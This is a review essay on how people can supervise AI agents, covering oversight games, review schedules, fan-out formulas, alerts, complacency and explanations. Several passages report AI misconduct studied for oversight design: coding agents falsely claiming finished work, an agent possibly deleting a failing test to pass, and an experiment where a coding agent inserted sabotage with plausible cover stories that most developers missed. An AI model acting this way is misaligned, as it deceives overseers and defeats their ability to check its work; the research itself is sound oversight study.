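In Overman and Bayati's model, oversight happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. They give the human no way to override an agent that plays, to isolate what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. The developer at the online shop could override the agent, and she did so when she halted the work on the tax module without being asked.

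Their main guarantee requires the interaction to be a potential game. In such a game, when only one side changes its behaviour, that side's gain or loss equals the change in a shared function called the potential. Each side's total payoff is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other side does.

The guarantee also requires that the human's remainder not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. This "ask-burden" assumption means that she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

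Under the first theorem, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human does not lose. If the agent gains 3, for example, the potential must have risen by 3, because the agent's remainder depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed. The human gains the same 3, plus any change in her remainder, which is not negative under the ask-burden assumption. The result extends to a series of such switches, so an agent could become steadily more autonomous without making the human worse off.

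The proof depends largely on its assumptions. The ask-burden assumption could fail for a supervisor who learns from the agent's questions. If answering them keeps her familiar with the code, as Bainbridge's operators stayed familiar with their plants by running them by hand, she loses that benefit when the questions stop.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The first theorem then becomes trivial, since anything that benefits one benefits the other equally. But Overman and Bayati prove two further results for this case.

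By the second theorem, if any safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight on its own without making an unsafe action possible. By the third, if each correction lowers performance on the original task by at most a small amount compared with the agent's usual behaviour, the total loss is at most that amount divided by one minus the discount factor, which is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 times that amount.

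These results do not guarantee that the two sides will reach the safe arrangement. The human gains nothing by overseeing if the agent never asks, and the agent gains nothing by asking if the human never oversees, so always playing and always trusting is also stable, even when it is unsafe. Dewatripont and Tirole's model has the same problem, with neither side making an effort because the other doesn't. Overman and Bayati's learning method is guaranteed to approach a stable arrangement, but not necessarily the safe one.

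The guarantee also weakens when the two sides' scores differ. If each side's score can differ from a shared score by up to 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent's switch to playing could lower the human's discounted total score by as much as 40. By comparison, the penalty for an unsafe action in the paper's first experiment is 50.

In that experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10-by-12 grid, then placed lava in three spots along its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. As the two learned when to ask and when to oversee, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2% of steps. That is still a high rate of intervention, though the grid is small and the lava blocks the main paths.

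For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. The instructions in these scenarios leave out something important. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. They trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

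So two models can learn to coordinate without discussing it, and to limit oversight to the steps that need it. But the experiment is of little use for understanding human supervisors, because its "human" doesn't tire and oversight at a risky step always leads to a safe result, whereas a real supervisor may look and miss the error.

### Asking as a signal

In the Oversight Game, asking carries a penalty, and a question is wasted unless the human intervenes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) changes this by giving each side information the other lacks. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent knows whether its proposal is sound.

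Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf quickly. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. Her payoff from the fast retrieval is 430 if the shelf is sound and -840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so her expected payoff is 49 and she would let the robot proceed. If she treats a request for oversight as routine, she will trust the robot even when it asks. Asking then achieves nothing, so the robot proceeds without asking and the stack collapses.

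Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer the hazard from the request, and she stops the retrieval. In this example, asking reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot assigns a 50% probability to her being the kind of operator who would want to stop. Averaged over sound and unsound shelves, the payoff is 96 higher than if the robot never asked.

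Tong attributes the harm in the first case to communication that isn't credible. It occurs when the operator's estimate of the danger is too low for her to intervene without a warning (below about 34% in this example). A supervisor of a reliable agent will usually be in that position. Tong also gives a software example of the same problem, in which a coding agent knows that its proposed change will expose a bug in a company's login system, but the chief executive supervising it can't tell.

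Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can keep asking until she takes its warnings seriously. In Tong's version of the second approach, she trusts the robot in the first round and changes her mind only afterwards. The burden of asking comes before the benefit, so asking has to be somewhat more valuable to be worth starting. A question can be worthwhile even if she doesn't intervene, because it changes how she responds to the next one.

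This affects who should bear the cost of asking. In one version of Overman and Bayati's game, the human bears all of it, and their guarantee still holds if she values the outcome at least as much as the agent does. Tong's model has a single shared payoff, so it doesn't determine who should bear the cost, but it shows why the operator needs questions to be informative. With the payoffs above, if only 1% of proposals were hazardous, a request would persuade her to stop the robot only if the robot asked about fewer than roughly 2% of its safe proposals. An agent whose questions cost its own side nothing has little reason to be so selective, which strengthens the case for charging the sender, as Van Zandt proposes. But if the charge is too high, the operator loses warnings she needs. In the warehouse example, asking stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 420.

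### Spacing reviews over a long task

A supervisor can also decide in advance when to look, without waiting for the agent to ask. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an agent that builds something in a fixed number of stages and a person who can review its work only a few times. The longer the agent works without a review, the further its output is likely to drift from what the person wants. Each review corrects part of the accumulated error and guides the stages that follow. But later reviews take more work because the person has to read a longer draft.

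The main result is that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. If reading takes almost no effort, the gaps should be nearly equal. As reading takes more effort, the reviews should move towards the start of the work.

Luo and Ding give a procedure for finding the best review schedule when drift grows steadily and reading effort is proportional to length. Suppose there are ten stages and three reviews, and each review halves the error in the work it covers. If the effort of reading one stage counts a tenth as much as the error that each further stage of drift adds, the best times to review are after stages 3, 6 and 9. If the two count equally, the best times are after stages 1, 3 and 7. If reading counts more than six times as much, the best times are after stages 1, 2 and 3.

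The experiments tested several schedules on two tasks. An agent wrote the related-work sections for 40 research papers in one and built ten web pages in the other. Language models played the reviewer and graded the results from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: tokens read | Related work: quality | Web page: total stages read | Web page: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
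| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Some review clearly helped, but the evidence about spacing is weaker. For related work, the last three schedules scored within 0.05 of each other, well inside the standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. The late schedule looks worse mainly because the drafts under review were longer, so the reviewer had to read more. On the web pages, waiting until stage 7 did reduce quality, but the nearly even schedule beat one of the two schedules with widening gaps.

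The principle also depends on the reviewer rereading everything each time. If she could read only what had changed since her last review, her total reading would depend only on when the final review took place, and in Luo and Ding's model the best gaps between reviews would again be nearly equal. A tool that reliably shows a supervisor what has changed would therefore reduce the reading she must do to keep checking late in a task.

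### Corrections that hide the agent's error rate

All of these calculations need an estimate of how often the agent is wrong, and oversight can distort that estimate. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes that people use the least oversight that still meets a quality target, and works out the consequences mathematically. In one example, the agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will think it is 35% better than it is. Azevedo calls this masking, and concludes that decisions about autonomy should use the agent's record before correction.

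Masking could lead a supervisor to review less when the agent depends on her. In another example, an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the output she reviews, and the target is 80% accuracy after review. She has to review at least 85% of the output. By the same formula, she would need to review only about 31% if the agent were right 75% of the time. Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, but masking follows from simple arithmetic and will occur wherever people record only the corrected result, so the shop would need to count the developer's fixes.

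### When the agent doesn't recognise the risk

The models of asking share a weakness: they rely on the agent to recognise a risk and report it. The expected-value rule depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. Wang and colleagues' agents know which piece of information is missing, and Tong's robot knows for certain whether the shelf is sound. In the Oversight Game, the human can't stop an agent that fails to ask. If the agent asks about 60 of every 100 dangerous actions and the human catches 80% of those, she stops 48, and she would stop only 60 even if she caught every one it asked about.

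Overman and Bayati reply that they don't expect their conditions to hold naturally, but treat them as "specifications for the oversight interface", which the designer meets by choosing the charges and penalties. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about incentives, because an agent's maker largely controls what its training rewards and can penalise unsafe actions much more heavily than questions. But the penalty may have to be very large. With the charges from the grid experiment (0.1 each for asking and overseeing) and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula guarantees safety only if the penalty exceeds 20 divided by the lowest probability with which an unsafe policy leads to a violation. If that probability is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 2,000.

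The reply is less convincing about knowledge, because a penalty for failing to report a risk doesn't help an agent that cannot see it. Their tool-use experiment is some evidence that training can teach agents to recognise risks, since the agent asked at nearly every risky step in scenarios it hadn't seen, without labels marking those steps. But the agent learned from training scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 had already identified the risks, using notes by the benchmark's creators. The result therefore supports relying on an agent to report familiar kinds of risk. It is little evidence about risks that nobody thought to include, or about agents that conceal poor work, as in the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

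The expected-value rule also shows when a supervisor should check actions the agent hasn't asked about. Suppose a wrong action loses $500, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes $2 worth of the supervisor's attention. Checking then breaks even when 0.5% of the actions checked are wrong. If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, and it asks about three-quarters of those and no others, about 0.5% of the remaining actions are wrong. If it asks about a smaller share of its errors, and the supervisor can't tell which of the remaining actions are riskier, she should check them all.

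To find out which side of that line the agent is on, she has to check some of the actions it didn't ask about. If she checked 750 of them at random and found nothing wrong, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of all such actions were wrong, allowing for the errors she would miss. This would cost $1,500 of her attention, and she would have to repeat it if an update changed the agent's behavior. The agent can't do this for her, because the purpose is to find errors it failed to report. Scheduled reviews like those Luo and Ding study could provide some of the sample, since their timing doesn't depend on the agent noticing a problem.

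## Workload experiments on how many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor can't run very many agents if spot checks on just one can use up $1,500 worth of her attention. Robotics researchers faced the same limit two decades ago and wrote a formula for it.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how much attention the agent needs each time the supervisor turns to it. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and fan-out as one measure of how much attention the robot needs.

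Suppose an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. It takes up 3 minutes in every 30, or a tenth of the supervisor's time, so she can look after ten of them. In general:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

The "plus one" is the agent the developer is dealing with while the other nine work. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood count only active robots, so they include the extra one only if it keeps working during the interaction. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. An agent that stops to ask a question is like the factory robot, so a developer with ten such agents has at most nine working while she answers one.

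Now suppose the agents improve and can work alone for 57 minutes. If each still needs only 3 minutes of attention, she can supervise 20. But an agent that works longer usually produces more to check. If interaction time rises to 5.7 minutes, a tenth of the run time, she can supervise only 11. At that ratio, the limit is 11 whether the agents run for an hour or a week. Longer runs let her supervise more agents only if interaction time grows more slowly than run time.

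Neglect time is also useful only if it comes in long enough stretches. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes "micro-waits", brief and unpredictable periods in which an agent leaves its user idle. If an agent works for two minutes and the developer needs most of that time to remember what another agent was doing, the formula overstates how much free time she can use.

### Racing robots through a maze

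Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula with simulated robots. Each participant used 18 robots to find and touch ten targets in a maze as fast as possible. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a route around obstacles they sensed nearby. Some early participants took their pay without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to eight-person races with cash prizes.

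When obstacles covered 35% of the maze, people kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones. When obstacles covered 22%, they kept 9.1 planning robots active. A person could therefore manage nearly twice as many of the same robots when the task was easier, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how many agents one person can supervise.

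Users spend most interaction time thinking, so Olsen and Wood calculated it indirectly, by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the number of active robots. Interaction time was about the same for all three types of robot, as the formula predicts when the controls are identical. A smaller display that forced people to scroll raised interaction time by 25% to 46%, and the number of planning robots people kept active fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

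However, interaction time varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into finding the robot that needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two should take longer when there are more robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots so that people could leave each one alone for longer, the number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but the calculated attention per robot also rose by nearly 40%. Measurements of one person supervising one agent will therefore lead to an overestimate of how many agents a person can supervise at once.

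Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone until they got stuck. This method overestimated neglect time, because people intervened early when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to sort out a small problem. A similar gap probably exists between the length of task an AI agent can complete in a test and the time a supervisor will leave it alone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) also relates the free time a robot gives its operator to the design of the interface as well as to the robot's autonomy.

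### Agents left waiting

The basic formula works best if agents need attention in turn. In practice, two may need it at once, or one may need it without the supervisor noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for uncrewed aircraft by adding these waits to the interaction time:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait to be noticed) + 1*

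With 27 minutes of neglect time and 3 of interaction time, a one-minute wait in the queue and a two-minute wait to be noticed reduce the fan-out from 10 to 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell found that even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only by exception, the wait to be noticed cut estimated capacity by 36%, which would reduce ten agents to about six.

The correction counts an agent's waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. That is reasonable for aircraft, since Cummings and Mitchell warn that waits could lead to a system failure, but it is too strict for a coding agent, which usually loses only time. A standard queueing model suits coding agents better. Suppose each of ten agents runs for an average of 27 minutes, then needs an average of 3 minutes of attention, and both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution). Each agent then waits about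 six minutes for attention, and about 7.5 agents are working at any moment, compared with nine if none had to wait. The supervisor still has nothing to do for about a sixth of the day, because the requests come in bunches.

She could add an eleventh agent to fill the gaps, but every agent would then wait longer. In simulations of several operators sharing a group of robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Waiting would also be less wasteful if agents kept working and searching after they asked a question, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends. The developer could then finish what she is doing before she answers.

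### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can, which is surprising given these estimates. Their evidence comes from a military field exercise in November 2021, part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence. One person, the swarm commander, directed them through a virtual reality headset from a room with no view of the robots. On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

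The commanders wore chest straps that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and microphones that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software trained on data from an earlier experiment turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

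Overload appeared in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. It came in bursts and occurred in eight of the twelve recorded shifts. On the day official visitors watched, the commander had to launch everything at once and keep it moving for 35 minutes. Overload appeared in 16% of the estimates from that period, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift.

The worst stretch came the next day and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get instructions through to a restarted system with 30 simulated vehicles. The number of robots doesn't explain it, because about half an hour later the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work and the scores stayed mostly in the normal range. A supervisor whose agents can all be interrupted by the same fault, such as a broken test server, should probably plan for the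 workload during such a fault instead of the average workload.

The commanders could handle so many robots because they rarely dealt with them one by one. Oregon State University's account compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. On the visitors' day, the opening plan consisted of eight instructions, each covering several vehicles. Software could choose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles planned their own routes and dealt with many blockages. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when only simulated drones were safe to launch and the software might have sent real ones, so the commander had to select vehicles individually.

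The 3% figure is rough. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload, probably the heaviest part of the job, using an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed on every shift, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety and relayed messages. The exercise also didn't vary the number of robots while holding everything else constant, so it can't show how many robots one commander can supervise.

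### Alerts for people running several coding agents

The swarm commander's headset combined an overview with sounds and spoken warnings, but developers who run several coding agents have mostly had to check on them by looking. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly did this, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Ten had arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but they often looked up from their current task too late. They most consistently missed requests for clarification and errors, which needed the fastest response. One developer would find a session "stuck there".

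Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, then built a tool and tested it in August 2026 on 16 developers who had some experience of running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two comparable small apps for up to 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without, in varying order. Each app came with six tickets, or small specified jobs. The tool worked out which tickets could run at the same time without clashing, kept a summary of each session, and showed a dashboard on which an agent's card blinked when the agent needed an answer. Without the tool, developers could open as many sessions as they liked but had to keep track of them themselves.

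| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Developers also completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool. Their peak number of agents rose by only about 40%, so the tool probably did more than let them run extra agents. It may have prevented clashes or shortened the time agents spent waiting. No developer had only the alerts or only the planning, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

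The developers did not have to review any code, and Long and colleagues did not measure how well they checked it. The results therefore show that people can keep more agents busy when the system shows them where to look, but not that they can take responsibility for more agents' work. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

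Some developers also missed the work that the tool had taken over. Two explained that going from session to session and working out what each agent had done refreshed their memory of it. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". These comments describe a small-scale version of the problem Bainbridge warned about, in which operators have to take over a process they haven't been running. They suggest that some of the effort of scanning helps when something goes wrong, although 20-minute sessions are too short to show how much.

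### False alarms and missed ones

Alerts help only if they are reasonably accurate. Research on warning systems distinguishes the habit of responding when an alarm sounds, called compliance, from the habit of leaving things alone when it doesn't, called reliance. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed alarms should reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task by hand while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled results from earlier experiments and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable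 was worse than none.

Even an accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings when problems are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 agent runs contain a serious mistake, and an alarm catches 95% of those but also goes off for 5% of the other runs. It will go off about 59 times, and fewer than 10 of those warnings will be real. A supervisor who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly. If the designer makes the alarm less sensitive to reduce false warnings, it will miss more of the mistakes.

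The finding that false alarms are worse than misses may not hold for serious risks, because it depends on the consequences of each error. In the laboratory tasks, a false alarm pulled people away from other work and a miss lowered their score. A coding agent that fails to flag its own deletion of a customer database does far more damage than one that asks an unnecessary question.

Coding agents can also falsely report success, a problem the robot studies rarely had to consider. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% of the developers surveyed said they often encountered agents claiming to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A dashboard that marks a task complete based only on the agent's report will repeat these errors, so a completion alert should depend on a test that the agent can't pass just by saying it is done.

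### Why people stop looking

If alerts are imperfect, the supervisor has to do some of the monitoring herself. Two problems make this difficult, and they need different remedies.

One is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare events as they keep watching for them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth gave the classic demonstration in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His participants watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, the limit Bainbridge had in mind. Shorter shifts help with this problem.

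The other is complacency, in which people check an automated system less than they should because it usually works. It can appear even when they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and asked them to catch any faults it missed. Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low reliability. Another group, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all of the failures.

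The gauges were no harder to read in the first case, so the low detection rate came from having other tasks to do. The wider literature supports this conclusion. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. People give their attention to the tasks that seem to need it, so they tend to neglect a system that has worked all morning.

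This is a problem for anyone supervising several agents, because the other agents are the competing tasks. Each agent that asks a question draws attention from the ones that don't, including any that are doing the wrong thing. When agents are more reliable, they make fewer errors, but their supervisor is more likely to miss each one. A company could occasionally plant known mistakes in its agents' output, which might keep reviewers alert much as an erratic agent would, and would also measure how many of those mistakes they catch.

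Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The experimenters attributed most of the failures to minimal code review and a smaller share to the agent's plausible cover stories. Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so these rates may overstate how often developers miss problems in everyday work.

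Some reduced checking is deliberate. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Others described staying active in the conversation without thinking much about its content, so clicks and replies in a log are weak evidence of supervision.

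### From vehicles to code

The machines and numbers in the robot research are out of date. The formula still applies to AI agents, as do the findings that switching between agents takes time and that delays in noticing when one needs attention reduce capacity. But a supervisor can see what a vehicle is doing much more easily than she can judge a piece of software or writing.

Olsen and Wood could treat a robot as active while it was moving, because their robots stopped when they got stuck. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task keeps producing code and looks the same from the outside as one doing well. Its true neglect time ends when it goes wrong, but the supervisor finds out only by checking later. Measuring neglect time by how long agents run before stopping therefore overestimates both neglect time and fan-out.

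The formula also assumes that the machines work separately. Vehicles can each cover a different part of a town, but agents working on the same program may edit the same files. Fourteen of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment had already experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. One developer they interviewed found that reconciling these edits took longer than doing the jobs one after another, so in that case adding an agent lowers total output.

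The biggest difference is how much there is to read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. An average adult reads about 5.3 tokens per second. At the slower rate, an agent writing continuously for 27 minutes would produce about 55,000 tokens, and in 3 minutes the supervisor could read fewer than 1,000 of them, or under 2%. Much of that output is working notes that nobody needs to read, and agents do pause to run tests. Even so, she can reach a fan-out of ten only by leaving nearly all of the output unread.

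A supervisor can therefore reach almost any fan-out by checking less. In the swarm, neglected drones visibly sat blocked over the launch area until someone moved them, but a coding agent's unchecked mistake may not show up until weeks later, as a wrong refund or a security hole. A claim that someone supervises 20 agents means little unless we also know what share of their errors she catches. Measuring that share would require an experiment that plants errors in the agents' work, varies the number of agents, and counts the errors that get through.

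## Experiments on whether an agent's explanations lighten the human's work

A supervisor who can read less than 2% of what her agents write depends on what they tell her about the rest. But an explanation saves her effort only if reading it and then checking the work takes less time than checking the work without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer needs 30 minutes to check the new checkout, and her time costs $60 an hour. The change has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would lose $500, and her check would catch it 80% of the time. Checking prevents an expected loss of $20 but costs $30, so she would do better to accept the change unread. If the agent adds an account of how it did the job, which takes five minutes to read and leaves 28 minutes of checking, the cost rises to $33. If it instead shows a sample refund in each currency beside the matching entries in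 the shop's ledger, and she can finish in 12 minutes, the check costs $12 and is worth doing.

An explanation can also change how likely she thinks a mistake is. If the agent's account persuades her that the chance is only 1% when it is still 5%, checking seems to save just $4, and she skips even the 12-minute version. A persuasive account can therefore make her check less, whereas a checkable one can make her check more.

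### Mazes with a highlighted path

In early experiments, explanations mostly failed to reduce overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, checking an AI's calorie count for each ingredient in a photo of a meal is about as hard as guessing the meal's calories yourself.

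They tested this idea on 731 people recruited online. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

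| What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written path | 340 (170 from the first study) | Overreliance was higher with the written path |
| How obvious the AI's error was | 286 (31 new) | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
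| Bonus of 1 or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| Pay that people would give up to see the path | 76 | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than a written one |

The effect of maze size was clear at the extremes. In the largest mazes, the highlighted path lowered overreliance by an estimated 1.74 in the units of the statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). In the smallest, the estimate was 0.16, with an interval from well below zero to well above it. The result for the blue path is much less certain because only 15 people saw it.

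The written path most resembles an AI agent's report, and it did no better than no explanation. It contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each word onto the maze, much as a developer has to match a sentence in a report to a line of code. The bonus result suggests that overreliance is partly a choice, since people check more when they stand to gain more from a right answer. A company that rewards its developers only for finished tickets should therefore expect less checking.

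The simulated AI's explanations exposed every error to anyone who followed the path, but a real agent's explanations don't always do this. If the shop's agent has misunderstood the refund rule, its explanation will probably be consistent with the misunderstanding, so the developer won't find the error by checking it.

### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes the same idea, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It compiles 29 results from earlier experiments to check whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

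In 24 of the 29 results, the explanation didn't allow verification. Most of these explanations showed which words or facts had influenced the AI most. In 21 of the 24, the team did no better than its better member. In the other three it beat both members, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the team did better every time. Those five came from trivia, other kinds of question answering, and mazes.

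The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the outcomes had been published. One of the five cases is the maze experiment, so the pattern isn't independent support for Vasconcelos and colleagues' result.

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the certificate in a hard computational problem, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick. Such checks can be better at confirming an answer than at refuting it. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the exit it leads to may still be the right one. Similarly, a developer who finds a flaw in an agent's argument hasn't shown that its code is wrong.

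They also argue that it hardly matters whether an explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. This is right for checking whether the answer is correct. The developer can check a refund against the right amount without knowing how the agent arrived at it. But she may also want to know whether the agent deleted a failing test to make its work pass. For that she needs either a truthful account or a record that the agent didn't write.

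Explanations can also do harm. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which an explanation raised people's trust whatever its quality, and others in which people who saw one before forming their own view stuck too closely to the AI's answer. One remedy is to make people wait or think first, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for supervisors. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier test of this remedy, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

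### Operators shown a machine's plans and reasons

Military researchers had been studying a similar question, which they called agent transparency, with operators of uncrewed vehicles. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had operators choose between two plans that a software agent recommended for each mission. At the lowest level of transparency, operators saw the basic plans. The next level added the agent's reasons, and the highest added its projections and uncertainty. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

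As transparency increased, operators made better choices and trusted the agent more, with no rise in workload or response time. They had information that the agent lacked, so they could see from its reasons where its plan had gone wrong. A developer who knows which team owns the tax module is in the same position. The display was also compact and designed for one kind of decision, whereas a coding agent's report may cover hundreds.

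More detail doesn't always help, though. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. Participants who saw the agent's reasons performed better and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. Participants given still more information about its reasoning did worse than those given only the reasons, and accepted more bad suggestions.

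### Reading a web agent's record

Agents that browse the web usually show a trace, a running record of their steps with summaries and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, to test how well people could find errors using a trace.

In the first study, employees of a technology company supervised an agent on three everyday jobs at once. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

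The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished job. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A description of the process can make an answer more believable without showing whether the agent carried out each step correctly. But participants felt lost when a summary left the process out.

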